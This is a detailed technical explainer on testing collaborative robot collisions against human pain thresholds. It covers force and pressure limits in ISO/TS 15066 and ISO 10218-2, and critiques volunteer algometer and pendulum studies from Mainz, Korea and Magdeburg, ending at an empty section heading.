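# Testing robot collisions against human pain: measuring devices, volunteer studies and contact limits

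## What a collision test measures and why pain sets the limit

In a robot collision test, a robot hits or squeezes an instrument that gives way roughly as a human body part would. Engineers run these tests on collaborative robots, which are robots used where people may share their space and touch them while they move. The tester compares the measured force and pressure with limits for that body part. These limits come largely from experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure on the body began to hurt.

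Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a test of this kind at the Czech Technical University in Prague. They fixed a spring-loaded measuring device to a table and brought a UR10e, a six-jointed arm weighing about 30 kg, down on it at 400 mm/s, roughly a third of walking pace. The device represented a hand trapped between the arm and the table, for which the limit is 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. Over 60 collisions, the device measured an average force of 98 ± 44 N. A layer of foam on top kept the robot's safety controller from interrupting the runs but also softened the impacts, and the team estimated the force without foam at about 117 ± 53 N.

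That average is below the limit, but each individual blow needs to be below it too. If the ± figure is a standard deviation and the readings were normally distributed, about a third of the unpadded blows would have exceeded 140 N. Rustler and colleagues attribute the scatter to off-centre hits and the timing of the stop command, and they present the numbers to demonstrate a control method, which is fair. They reported only force, but a full test also needs pressure. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance, an installation fails if either reading exceeds its limit.

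### Why contact is allowed at all

Factories have traditionally kept people away from moving robots, usually with a fence, but a fence rules out any job that needs both. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually known as ISO/TS 15066, argues that sharing a workspace combines the precision, power and endurance of robots with people's greater skill at solving imprecise problems.

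BGIA (2009), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, gives the example of a robot that plugs components into a console while a worker holds the loose cables out of its way. They work together for two minutes of each four-minute cycle, with the worker's hands and arms as little as 8 cm from the robot. No fence fits into that gap, and a light curtain that stopped the robot whenever a hand came near would make the job impossible. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* accepts that nobody can rule out a collision in such work, so the strain on the person has to stay low and tolerable when one happens.

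Power and force limiting is a safety method that permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below set limits. ISO/TS 15066 also lists a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, and keeping a safe distance by monitoring speed and separation, but only power and force limiting depends on an accidental blow being tolerable. Designers keep force and pressure below these limits with torque sensing, speed caps, padding and rounded edges. BGIA still classes these collisions as undesired events, and DGUV forbids any contact with the eyes or larynx.

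### Impact, pinching and effective mass

An impact, which the standards call transient contact, is a brief blow from which the body part can recoil, like a knock from an elbow in a corridor. Pinching, which they call quasi-static contact, is slow or sustained squeezing of a trapped body part, like fingers in a closing drawer. COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) describes a typical pinch in robot work, in which an operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten an object and the gripper catches the hand against the object.

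An impact and a pinch look different on a force recording. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes the force of an impact as rising sharply and then falling, and the force of a pinch as building slowly and continuing after the robot has stopped. Many real collisions contain both. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that the impact typically comes first, followed by sustained contact. The distinction matters because the standards allow at least twice as much force in an impact as in a pinch on most of the body, though not on the head.

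The force of an impact depends on the robot's speed, the stiffness of the body part and the effective mass, which is the mass that a robot or body part presents at the contact point, in the direction of contact. A door has the same weight wherever a person pushes it, but it moves easily at the handle and hardly at all near the hinge. A robot arm behaves similarly, and its effective mass also changes as the joints fold and stretch. Rustler and colleagues calculated the effective mass of their UR10e along its whole path. It was mostly lower than the standard's rule of thumb, which is half the mass of the moving parts, but it started out higher on one section close to the base, where the arm is like the hinge end of the door.

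### Why force alone is not enough

Force is the total push. Pressure is that push divided by the area it acts on. Take a force of 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg:

- spread over 10 cm², it gives 100 ÷ 10 = 10 N/cm²;
- spread over 0.5 cm², roughly the blunt end of a pencil, it gives 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 N/cm².

A drawing pin works on this principle, since the force is the same at the head and the point but only the head is comfortable to press. DGUV sets the pinching limit for the back of the hand at 190 or 200 N/cm², depending on which hand it is. The wide contact would pass easily, but the narrow one would be at or above that limit, even though 100 N is well below the force limit of 140 N. Real contacts tend to produce higher pressures than dividing force by area suggests, because pressure concentrates at edges and corners. Testers therefore look for peak pressure, the highest local pressure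 anywhere in the contact area during a contact.

A pressure limit alone is not enough, because a thick cushion on a robot arm can reduce the pressure on the skin to almost nothing while the arm still pushes with its full force. DGUV keeps the force limit to protect the deeper tissue under a soft contact and to stop the robot from knocking the operator over.

BGIA showed how contact area determines which of the two limits applies. With assumed limits for a hand of 135 N for force and 50 N/cm² for pressure, a contact reaches both limits at once when its area is 135 ÷ 50 = 2.7 cm². Below that area the pressure limit applies, so a contact of 1 cm² may carry only 50 N. Above it the force limit applies, so a contact of 10 cm² may carry only 135 N, although the pressure limit alone would allow 500 N.

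Contact area also distinguishes blunt from semi-sharp contact. Blunt contact is with a broad, soft surface, like a padded chair arm against the hip, while semi-sharp contact is with a small surface with rounded edges, like the corner of a phone in its case. Behrens and colleagues used a foam disc 30 mm across for blunt contact and an aluminium block 14 mm square, with edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm, for semi-sharp. They count a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp, and ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. A designer should therefore remove the pencil end in the calculation above before anybody sets up a measuring device.

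### Why the onset of pain

The pain-onset threshold is the load at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain. A person who slowly presses a thumbnail into a fingertip will feel this change happen quite abruptly. The threshold is a useful limit because pain usually begins before damage occurs. *Collisions with robots without risk of injury* (2014) gives the example of a person who walks into the edge of a table, feels pain at once and finds the bruise later.

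Behrens and colleagues first tested arms and legs, which tolerate load well, to check that pain comes before injury. They found that pain set in at forces significantly lower than those that can injure. Their physicians let them test more delicate places, such as the abdomen, only after this result. They did not test the neck muscle because of the nerves beneath it.

Pain onset is also a practical limit because researchers can measure it on living people, one body region at a time. A volunteer can report the first hint of pain and end the test immediately, whereas no ethics committee would approve raising the load until it caused serious injury. Experiments on cadavers and animals do go that far, but Behrens and colleagues judged them a poor substitute because they often involve loads that would typically be fatal.

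Only some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on pain. The pressure limits come from a pain study of 100 volunteers at the University of Mainz. The force limits come from a review of 180 sources on injury and aim to keep any harm below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries by severity. Behrens and colleagues describe the data from the literature as unverified, and they ran their own study of 112 people to replace them.

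Volunteers cannot be hit at every new workstation, so an instrument has to take their place, as crash-test dummies do in car tests. The instrument is biofidelic if it responds to a load as the body part it represents would. This matters because the force of a blow depends on what it hits. The same punch produces more force against a wall than against a cushion. A device stiffer than a real forearm would tend to read too high, and a softer one too low, so a dangerous robot could pass the test. DGUV's *Test apparatus* describes one such instrument, which imitates the give of different body parts with springs and plastic plates and records both the total force and the highest local pressure.

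### How the standards developed

KANBrief (2010) reported that the robot standards of the time lacked adequate safety requirements and test methods for judging collision injuries. The BG/BGIA recommendations, which BGIA and German insurers published in October 2009 and revised in 2011, addressed this gap with force and pressure limits for 15 body regions. BGIA drew the limits from the literature and called them orientation values that later research might change.

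Research changed the limits, at least those for pressure. The 2009 pressure limit for hands and fingers was 60 N/cm². After the Mainz study, it rose to between 190 and 300 N/cm², depending on the spot, while the force limit for pinching rose only from 135 to 140 N. ISO adopted the new values in ISO/TS 15066 in February 2016, noting that it expected them to change.

That specification gave limits for force and pressure but no method for measuring either. The Robotic Industries Association (RIA), a US trade body, addressed the gap in 2018 with *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (RIA TR R15.806). ISO published an international counterpart in November 2023, *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672), which covers the measuring devices, the measurements and the analysis of the readings.

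In February 2025, ISO added most of this material to ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, published as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Annex M contains the contact limits and Annex N the validation method. Both annexes are informative, meaning they are guidance rather than binding requirements. Zanella and colleagues found that the 2016 limits went into Annex M unchanged, including the force values that Behrens and colleagues had set out to replace. A revision has started. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists an international project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

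### The application is what gets assessed

The 2025 edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO holds that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, and it defines the application as the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* covered a 2016 safety conference where Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Such a robot might pass every collision test with an empty flange and still cut someone when it holds the knife.

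RIA had drawn the same conclusion, warning buyers that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box". According to Manufacturing Dive, the revised US standard, R15.06, has made the same change of wording. People still use "collaborative robot" as shorthand for a robot used in such an application, which does little harm as long as nobody takes the term to mean that the robot is certified as safe. ISO 10218-2 covers industrial workplaces with trained adults, and it excludes household machines and service robots that the public can approach.

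Treating the task program as part of the application creates a difficulty for robots controlled by a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor input, such as camera images, into motion while the robot is running. Nobody writes the robot's path beforehand, and the arm may take a different path whenever the scene changes.

Collision testing was developed for robots that repeat the same movements. DGUV lets testers measure only a few selected contacts if the robot's paths are well planned, and it notes that changing the program or the parts can alter the loads and require a new inspection. BGIA's console robot relied on repetition even more. Its force readings stayed within 8 N of a fixed curve over 100 test runs, and the controller treated any larger deviation as a collision. A policy that makes the robot reach differently for each part has no such curve, and it arguably changes the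 program on every cycle.

In *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), Markus Bechtel of the sensor maker SICK says AI-assisted systems were among the developments that made the 2025 revision necessary. The limits for a hand stay the same when a learned policy controls the robot, but the tester can no longer assume that the blow on the measuring device was the hardest the robot would deliver.

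## Volunteer studies of slow pressure

Researchers study pinching with an algometer, an instrument that presses on the body with slowly rising force until the person reports pain. The University of Mainz did this from 2011 to 2014 in project FP 0317, the study on which the pressure limits are based. Groups in South Korea and in Magdeburg, Germany, have since repeated parts of that study. The Magdeburg group measured peak pressures so much lower than those from Mainz that ordinary differences between volunteers are unlikely to explain the gap.

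### How an algometer test works

The operator first fixes the body part in place, since an arm that moves backwards reduces the pressure on it. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the Mainz rig, in which volunteers sat or stood while supports such as vacuum mattresses held them still. The operator then lined up a square plunger at right angles to the skin. Its face measured 14 × 14 mm and had rounded edges and corners. Behrens and colleagues later copied this shape for their semi-sharp block.

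The machine pushed the plunger in with a force that rose by 5 N every second, about the weight of half a litre of water. The study's final report, *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), gives a slower rate of 2 N/s for the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle, where people are more sensitive or an injury is more likely.

The volunteer pressed a handheld button when the growing pressure first became painful. For a typical fingertip this took about 12 seconds. The plunger then withdrew, and the computer saved the force and peak pressure at the moment of the button press. A thin film glued to the plunger measured the pressure with 184 sensor cells of about 1 mm² each. Afterwards the volunteer rated the pain from 0 to 20, and the examiner checked the skin for marks.

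In *Autoalgometry*, 50 volunteers pushed a finger against a small metal tip, quickly or slowly, and the pain threshold was higher when the pressure rose faster. Reaction time probably accounts for part of this, because the force keeps rising while the volunteer presses the button. At 5 N/s, a delay of a third of a second adds about 1.7 N. Some later studies instead moved the plunger forward at a constant 1 mm per second, which makes the force rise slowly on a soft belly and quickly on a shin.

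Muttray and colleagues in Mainz had planned to lay a loose pressure film under a round plunger, but the film creased, the volunteers felt the creases as sharp points, and the thresholds came out too low. The researchers switched to a square plunger with the film glued on, although they could not fit sensor cells over its corners. They tested the procedure in a pilot with ten volunteers, described in *Measuring mechanical pain* (2015), and began the main study in June 2012.

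### The Mainz study

Muttray and colleagues tested 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, of whom 40 worked in metalworking firms. They pressed 29 points between the forehead and the calf, three times each, usually over two days. They did not test the chest muscle on women, so each man received 87 presses and each woman 84. They left out the eyes and larynx because they considered them too risky to test, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

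These volunteers were less representative than DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) claims. Half were younger than 32, and the team excluded people with conditions such as diabetes or chronic pain. In a personality questionnaire, 77 of the 100 scored below average for neuroticism, so they may have been calmer than most people about being hurt by a machine. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* warns against applying the results directly to people who are ill.

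The chewing muscle was the most sensitive point, with a median threshold of 15 N, about the weight of a large bottle of water, compared with 58 N for the pad of the non-dominant forefinger. The legs generally tolerated more than twice as much force as the head. Women reported pain at about a quarter less force than men, but the difference ranged from 8% on the back of the dominant hand to 42% on the deltoid muscle of the upper arm. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds, most clearly on the hands and shins. Age made little difference.

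Individuals varied far more than these averages suggest. On the deltoid, one volunteer stopped the machine at an average of 10 N and another at 152 N. These differences were mostly stable. When a second examiner repeated the tests on 20 volunteers about a week later, the intraclass correlation for the average over all points was 0.95. This statistic is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people rather than between repeated tests of the same person, so 1 would mean perfect repeatability. The correlation was lower at single points, falling to 0.53 on the thigh and on the bone of the upper arm.

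The examiners also recorded marks on the skin. Most were patches of redness that faded within minutes, but the 12,047 presses also left 16 small bruises on ten people, mostly women. All the bruises were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and each appeared only after the same spot had been pressed more than once. One 65-year-old woman bruised on the pelvis at only 19 N, after an earlier press of 14 N. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for pinching healthy people. That is reasonable for a single pinch, but less certain for a machine that catches the same thigh several times in a shift.

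The peak pressures are harder to interpret than the forces. At the forefinger pad, the median peak was 185 N/cm². The plunger's face has an area of 1.96 cm², so a force of 58 N gives an average pressure of about 30 N/cm². The peak was about six times the average at the forefinger pad and nearly nine times the average at the chewing muscle.

### The Korean studies

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 with a plunger of the same area. They pressed 15 of the Mainz points, all on the non-dominant side, and left out the face below the forehead to protect its thin skin. Average thresholds ranged from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand.

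Park and colleagues told these men to wait until the pain reached a threshold of 4 to 5 on a scale of 10, which they described as half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. The Mainz volunteers stopped at the first noticeable pain, which for most people is much milder.

Age affected thresholds more in this group than in Mainz. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at all 15 points, by up to about a third. Repeatability was good or fair at most points but poor on the back of the hand, which is a problem because hands are among the parts most likely to come into contact with a robot. The team photographed the skin after each of 4,050 presses and found mostly dents and redness, plus four scratches. No marks lasted until the next day.

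Three years later, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) at the same university tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points for *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*. Each man signalled twice during a single press, first when the pressure became painful and again when he could hardly bear it or thought that going on might injure him. The operator used a small hard block to measure pressure and a wider, rubber-tipped cylinder to measure force.

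The men signalled the most they could bear at roughly two to six times the force at which they signalled the onset of pain. On the back of the non-dominant hand, for example, three quarters of them had signalled the onset of pain by 96 N and the most they could bear by 460 N (the 75th percentiles). The limits in ISO/TS 15066 fell between the two signals at nearly every point, including the 140 N force limit for that hand.

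Even at the higher loads, Han and colleagues found only a few minor bruises, and a specialist judged that nobody needed treatment. In the text they report no skin reaction of grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale, but they label two photographs as grade 3 in the caption, so the injuries may have been slightly worse than reported. The most common after-effect was tenderness over the breastbone and the lowest neck vertebra, where little tissue covers the bone. The men noticed it only when somebody pressed the spot.

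### Why the Mainz pressures are so high

Behrens and colleagues added a control group of six men and five women to their study to compare it with earlier ones. They used the same plunger shape as the Mainz team and asked the volunteers to stop at the first slight pain. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz peak pressures were on average 181% higher than the control group's, or about 2.8 times as high. The pressures from Park and colleagues differed from the control group's by only 20% on average.

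The contact limits use the 75th percentile, where the gap is just as large. The table gives peak pressures at that percentile in N/cm². The values are for the non-dominant hand, except in the study by Behrens and colleagues, who combined results from both hands.

| Body point | Muttray and colleagues (Mainz) | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues, pain onset | Behrens and colleagues, control group |
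|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 125 | 124 | 61 | 113 |
| Abdomen | 143 | 91 | 39 | 54 |
| Palm | 260 | 119 | 88 | 59 |
| Back of the hand | 193 | 234 | 148 | 171 |
| Thigh muscle | 246 | 94 | 71 | 74 |
| Calf muscle | 212 | 99 | 52 | 74 |

The Mainz and Magdeburg results are roughly similar for the forehead and the back of the hand, where bone lies just under the skin. They differ most for soft places such as the palm, thigh and calf. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide, even with only eleven people. Behrens and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 45 to 78 N/cm² for the palm, and even its upper end is less than a third of the Mainz value.

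The results from Park and colleagues also suggest that the Mainz pressures are too high. Their volunteers were all men and waited for stronger pain, both of which should have raised the readings. The readings were still less than half the Mainz values on the palm, thigh and calf.

Behrens and colleagues found the largest discrepancy on the abdomen, where the Mainz 90th-percentile pressure is 335 N/cm². They reasoned that a soft belly should spread the load evenly. If at least 1 cm² of the plunger carried that pressure, the total force would be at least 335 N, but they quote a Mainz force of only 36 N. This overstates the discrepancy because 36 N is the 75th-percentile force. The 90th-percentile force is 47 N, so the calculated force is still about seven times the Mainz value.

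Some of the confusion arises because the Mainz group republished its peak pressures in a journal paper as 80th percentiles, although the numbers are identical to the 90th percentiles in the 2014 report. Behrens and colleagues noticed this and compared them with their own 90th percentiles, so the different label cannot have caused the 181%.

The bare corners of the plunger are a more likely cause. Muttray and colleagues had to estimate the pressure there, and they did it in three steps:

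1. They increased the readings from cells on the plunger's rounded edges, because a sloping cell registers only the part of the push that acts straight into it. The steeper the slope, the larger the correction, up to a factor of 3.88.
2. They followed the trend in neighbouring cells along a straight line into each corner.
3. They added up the pressures over the whole plunger and scaled all of them until the total matched the force that the algometer had measured.

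The last step can magnify errors. If the film accounted for only a tenth of the force, every pressure went up tenfold. Muttray and colleagues judged the peaks implausible when the film accounted for less than 5% of the force, which happened in 310 of 8,420 presses. They left those presses out when they compared men with women. A press at 6% would have passed this check even though its pressures were multiplied by almost 17.

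Behrens and colleagues had the same gaps in their film, but filled them with a smooth curve instead of straight lines and scaled the result to the measured force. They began a computer simulation to check the estimates but ran out of money before finishing it, so neither laboratory has shown that its corner pressures are right.

The Mainz group's own explanation contradicts the idea that soft tissue spreads the load evenly. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues found that soft tissue produced higher pressure around the corners of the plunger. Marks on the skin support this finding. Muttray and colleagues saw small grazes under the corners and edges, mainly on soft tissue, and one man's belly swelled only where the corners had been. The load almost certainly concentrated there, but grazes don't show by how much. Geissler and colleagues advise caution with peak pressures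 on the abdomen, forehead, breastbone and spine, where repeated readings from the same person varied more.

Comparing forces offers a check, because they do not depend on the film. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, used the same plunger shape on 11 men and measured an average of 64 N at the lower end of the upper arm bone. The men in Mainz averaged 50 N at the corresponding point, which is fairly close, but their peak pressures averaged 164 N/cm², compared with 43 N/cm² for the Magdeburg control group. These are small groups of different people, but the pattern suggests that the laboratories differ mainly in how they turn film readings into a peak, and much less in the force at which pressing hurts.

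If the corrections exaggerated the peaks, the pressure limits based on those peaks are too high for soft areas such as the palm and thigh. A device that measures pressure without similar corrections could then pass a contact that most people would find painful.

### Contact size and the depth of the pain

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the size of the contact changes where pain begins. They distinguish superficial pain, which starts in the skin, from deep pain, which starts in the muscle or bone below. Skin has many fast nerve fibres that produce a brief, pricking pain, while deeper tissue has mainly slower fibres that produce a dull ache. People who stub a toe often feel a sting first and then a throb.

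The team pressed six places on the arm and hand with square aluminium blocks in three sizes. They repeated the tests after applying an anaesthetic cream that numbs the top 1 to 2 mm of skin. Without the cream, the average forces at the lower end of the upper arm bone were:

- 20 N for the 7 × 7 mm block, an average pressure of about 40 N/cm²;
- 64 N for the 14 × 14 mm block, about 32 N/cm²;
- 32 N for the 24 × 24 mm block, about 6 N/cm².

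The medium block needed the most force to cause pain at all six places. Pain therefore didn't depend on force alone, since the three blocks would then have hurt at the same force. Average pressure alone doesn't explain the result either, because the largest block would then have needed the most force, about 230 N to match the smallest. Lucas and colleagues reported only forces for these tests, so high pressure at the edges of the blocks could still be part of the explanation.

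The largest block hurt at half the force of the medium one, which does not fit the simple rule that a wider contact can always press at least as hard as a narrow one without hurting. The block's hard edges may have contributed, since a soft foam disc 30 mm across took an average of 59 N to hurt at the same bone in the main pinching tests by Behrens and colleagues.

The cream made the small and large blocks easier to tolerate. At the upper arm bone, the force for the large block rose from 32 N to 77 N, which suggests that the pain had started in the skin. The cream made no clear difference to the medium block, so that pain probably came from deeper tissue. Lucas and colleagues interpret this as a transition from loading the skin to loading deeper tissue. However, if the transition were steady, the cream would have had the least effect with the largest block, and its effect there was strong.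 They leave the mechanism to further studies, but suggest that a pain-sensing test dummy should have at least two layers of sensors.

Caution is also warranted because the tests with the cream came after those without it, the team did not test a placebo cream, and the operator knew which skin was numb. The operator raised the force by turning a crank and could not always keep it steady.

The measurements were fairly repeatable. Across three presses on the same man under the same conditions, the median standard deviation was 6.1 N, or about 14% of his average, and the median gap between his highest and lowest readings was 11.5 N. The intraclass correlation was 0.93, close to the Mainz figure for the average over all points. The difference between 64 N and 32 N is therefore much larger than the usual variation between presses.

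Lucas and colleagues tested only men because their funder wanted to exclude the influence of gender. They accept that this biases the results, and a dummy based on those results would represent only men. The Korean studies also tested only men. Women made up 48 of the 252 volunteers in the two Korean studies, the Mainz study, the Magdeburg control group and the test with the cream. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff note in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* that earlier research suggests women are more sensitive to pressure, but that estimates of the difference vary widely. If the Mainz estimate of a quarter is about right, a limit based only on the male groups would allow contacts that many women would find painful.

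## Volunteer studies of impacts

An algometer presses too slowly to imitate a collision with a moving robot, in which the force peaks within a few hundredths of a second. Measurements of impacts on volunteers were also rare. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes a search of more than 800 sources that found only a few usable impact studies, and these did not clearly define the level of pain or injury their figures represented. The Magdeburg group therefore built a machine that hits volunteers gently at first, then slightly harder each time until they say "stop".

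### The pendulum

The machine is a weight hanging from two parallel bars, each 0.8 m long. The operator pulls it back, hooks it onto a notched lever and lets go, and it hits the volunteer at the lowest point of its swing. Its top speed is 1.25 m/s, about walking pace, which it reaches after dropping 8 cm. Behrens and colleagues fitted the front with either the 30 mm foam disc for blunt contact or the 14 mm aluminium block for semi-sharp contact. A sensor behind the disc or block measured the force, and a film on the block measured the pressure.

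Most volunteers took two series of blows at each point, one with the pendulum loaded to 16.5 kg and one with 6.5 kg. Both masses are roughly in the range of a collaborative robot's effective mass in a collision. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the heavy series came first and the light one at least three days later. The operator could then safely start the light series at the speed that had caused pain in the heavy one, because a lighter pendulum produces less force at the same speed.

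Before each series, the operator secured the body part with straps and vacuum cushions. The volunteer wore a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds, because people who see a blow coming tense their muscles, which can change the result considerably. After each blow, the operator caught the pendulum as it bounced back and hooked it slightly higher, which raised the speed of the next blow by 0.05 m/s, or by 0.01 m/s for the head. The blows came about five seconds apart, so a volunteer could probably guess when the next one was due. Behrens and colleagues accept that some may still have braced themselves.

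The whole study, including the pinching tests, involved 112 people and 28 body points and produced about 29,000 individual results. The pendulum struck only 60 of these people. The team tested most points on 40 volunteers, but used 20 for the head, the lowest neck vertebra, the breastbone and the abdomen. It tested the chest muscle on ten men and no women.

According to DGUV's *Human-robot collaboration*, the physicians did not clear the head, chest and abdomen for testing until 2018. Behrens and Pliske explain that the neck muscle stayed off limits throughout because a blow there might make a volunteer black out and fall.

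The team had to estimate the missing limits for the neck muscle from other parts of the body. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske estimated 80 N for a blunt impact, based on the chewing muscle. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues estimated 110 N based on the temple, which is more than a third higher, although nobody had tested the neck muscle in the meantime.

None of the tests caused visible skin damage, and no volunteer reported lasting tenderness. But Behrens and Elkmann warn that a visual examination can miss injuries that an MRI scan would find, so the volunteers may have had slight undetected damage.

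### Finding the threshold between two blows

Volunteers can't use the pain switch from the pinching tests during an impact, because the blow is over before they can react. They can only say afterwards whether it hurt. The pain threshold therefore lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, a result statisticians call interval-censored.

Behrens and colleagues recorded the pain threshold as the midpoint between the force of the last painless blow and that of the first painful one. If a blow of 180 N did not hurt and the next, of 200 N, did, they recorded 190 N. If the first blow hurt, they recorded half its force. If even the fastest blow did not hurt, they recorded its force, although the person's true threshold must have been higher.

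The midpoint is usually a close enough estimate of the pain threshold. In the simple model that the team used to plan the tests, peak force rises in proportion to speed, so a step from 0.50 to 0.55 m/s raises the force by 10%, and the midpoint is wrong by about 5% at most. The error is larger for people who feel pain at very low speeds, where each step is a bigger fraction of the speed. Even so, it is small compared with the differences between people. With the foam disc on the back of the non-dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske recorded thresholds from 46 to 584 N.

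### What the 75th percentile means

A standard needs one limit for everybody, so Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to the thresholds at each point. They chose the log-logistic distribution, an S-shaped curve that matched most of their data best. It gives the share of people, F, who would feel pain at a force y:

F(y) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) ÷ α))

Here β₀ sets the position of the curve, and α describes how much people differ from one another. The share of men in the group is x, from 0 for only women to 1 for only men, and β₁ describes how much higher men's thresholds are. Solving the equation for y gives the force at which a chosen share of people, q, would feel pain:

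y = exp(β₀ + β₁x + α × ln(q ÷ (1 − q)))

For a blunt blow to the back of the hand, β₀ is 5.25 and α is 0.26. The team found no consistent difference between women and men there, so β₁ is 0. The calculation for two different limits is:

- for q = 0.75, ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10, so y = exp(5.25 + 0.26 × 1.10) ≈ 254 N;
- for q = 0.10, ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) = −2.20, so y = exp(5.25 − 0.26 × 2.20) ≈ 108 N.

Behrens and colleagues give the first value as 252 N, and the small difference comes from rounding the coefficients. This is the 75th percentile, which they used for all their proposed limits. It means that about three people in four would already feel slight pain at 252 N, although it is easy to misread as a limit that protects 75% of people.

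A limit that spares nine people in ten would be about 108 N, less than half as much. Since force rises roughly in proportion to speed, a robot that just meets the higher limit would have to slow to less than half its speed to meet the lower one. The choice of percentile therefore matters a great deal for production. Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile because ISO/TS 15066 also uses it for pinching pressures.

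The number of volunteers also limits how precise these values are. For the back of the hand, tested on 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 206 to 315 N. For a blunt blow to the forehead, tested on 20 people, the estimate is 142 N, with an interval from 90 to 240 N.

### Women and men

Behrens and colleagues checked for a difference between women and men at each body point under four conditions, pinching and impact with each of the two contact shapes. They included sex in the model for a point only if the difference was statistically significant in at least two of these conditions. Most points on the trunk, arms and legs met this requirement, but the head and most of the hand did not.

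Where sex did make a difference, a blunt blow had to be between 25% (forearm) and 73% (breastbone) more forceful to hurt men than to hurt women. The team cites a calculation that a study needs at least 41 women and 41 men to have a 70% chance of detecting a sex difference. The team tested most impact points on 16 women and 24 men, so the study could easily have missed a real difference on the hand.

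For a blunt blow to the deltoid muscle of the upper arm, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold, calculated from the published coefficients, is about 85 N for women and 143 N for men. Behrens and colleagues propose a single limit of 110 N for both sexes. According to their model, about nine in ten women and half of men would feel pain at that force.

They describe their limits as fitting a workforce that is 70% male. The coefficients give 122 N for such a group, but their table gives 115 N before rounding, which fits a group that is about 60% male, the actual share among the volunteers who took these blows. The mismatch makes the limit slightly stricter than they intended. The model cannot adjust the chest muscle's impact limits, because no women took part in those tests.

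### How much more people tolerate in an impact

The table shows some of the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose. Force limits apply to blunt contact and pressure limits to semi-sharp contact.

| Body point | Force, pinching (N) | Force, impact (N) | Pressure, pinching (N/cm²) | Pressure, impact (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 110 | 150 | 110 | 180 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
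| Deltoid muscle | 100 | 110 | 70 | 100 |
| Palm | 150 | 330 | 60 | 280 |
| Back of the hand | 150 | 250 | 170 | 470 |
| Thigh muscle | 140 | 200 | 70 | 160 |
| Middle of the shin | 150 | 260 | 130 | 370 |

On average, the blunt force at the 75th percentile was 1.8 times as high for an impact as for pinching, with a range from 1.1 to 2.7. For semi-sharp pressure, Behrens and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.8 and a range from 1.4 to 5.6. However, dividing the impact pressures in their table by the pinching pressures, point by point, gives an average of about 2.3, with a range from 1.2 on the abdomen to 4.7 on the palm. The same calculation for blunt force gives the reported average of 1.8.

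ISO/TS 15066 sets the impact limit for most of the body at twice the pinching force. The average measured ratio is fairly close to 2, but the ratio varies widely across the body. In the same table, the ratio for blunt force reaches 2 at only five of 24 places, four of them on the hand and fingers. Doubling is therefore reasonable for a fingertip but sets too high a limit for the deltoid, where the measured force was only about a fifth higher for impact than for pinching.

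These ratios mostly compare measurements from different people. One group of 41 took the blunt pinching tests on the trunk and limbs, and other groups took the blows. The pinching pressures come from the control group of only 11 people, so the pressure ratios are particularly uncertain. Behrens and Pliske also calculated the ratios using the much higher Mainz pressures for pinching. The ratio then fell below 1 at 18 of the 28 points, which would mean that a blow hurts at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze. The force readings showed the opposite, so Behrens and Pliske recommended using the control group's values.

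The type of load and the shape of the contact both significantly affected the force at which pain began, at every point tested. The statistical model allowed for some volunteers being more sensitive than others. On the back of the non-dominant hand, for example, pain began at an average of 88 N in a blow with the aluminium block and 207 N with the foam disc. A force limit measured with soft foam is therefore a poor guide to when a blow from a hard gripper finger will hurt.

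Behrens and Elkmann found in a preliminary analysis that the pendulum's weight had only a slight effect on the thresholds. This supports the decision to combine the results from both weights, which also keeps the limits simple enough for a standard. DGUV has submitted the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

### A comparison with Korea

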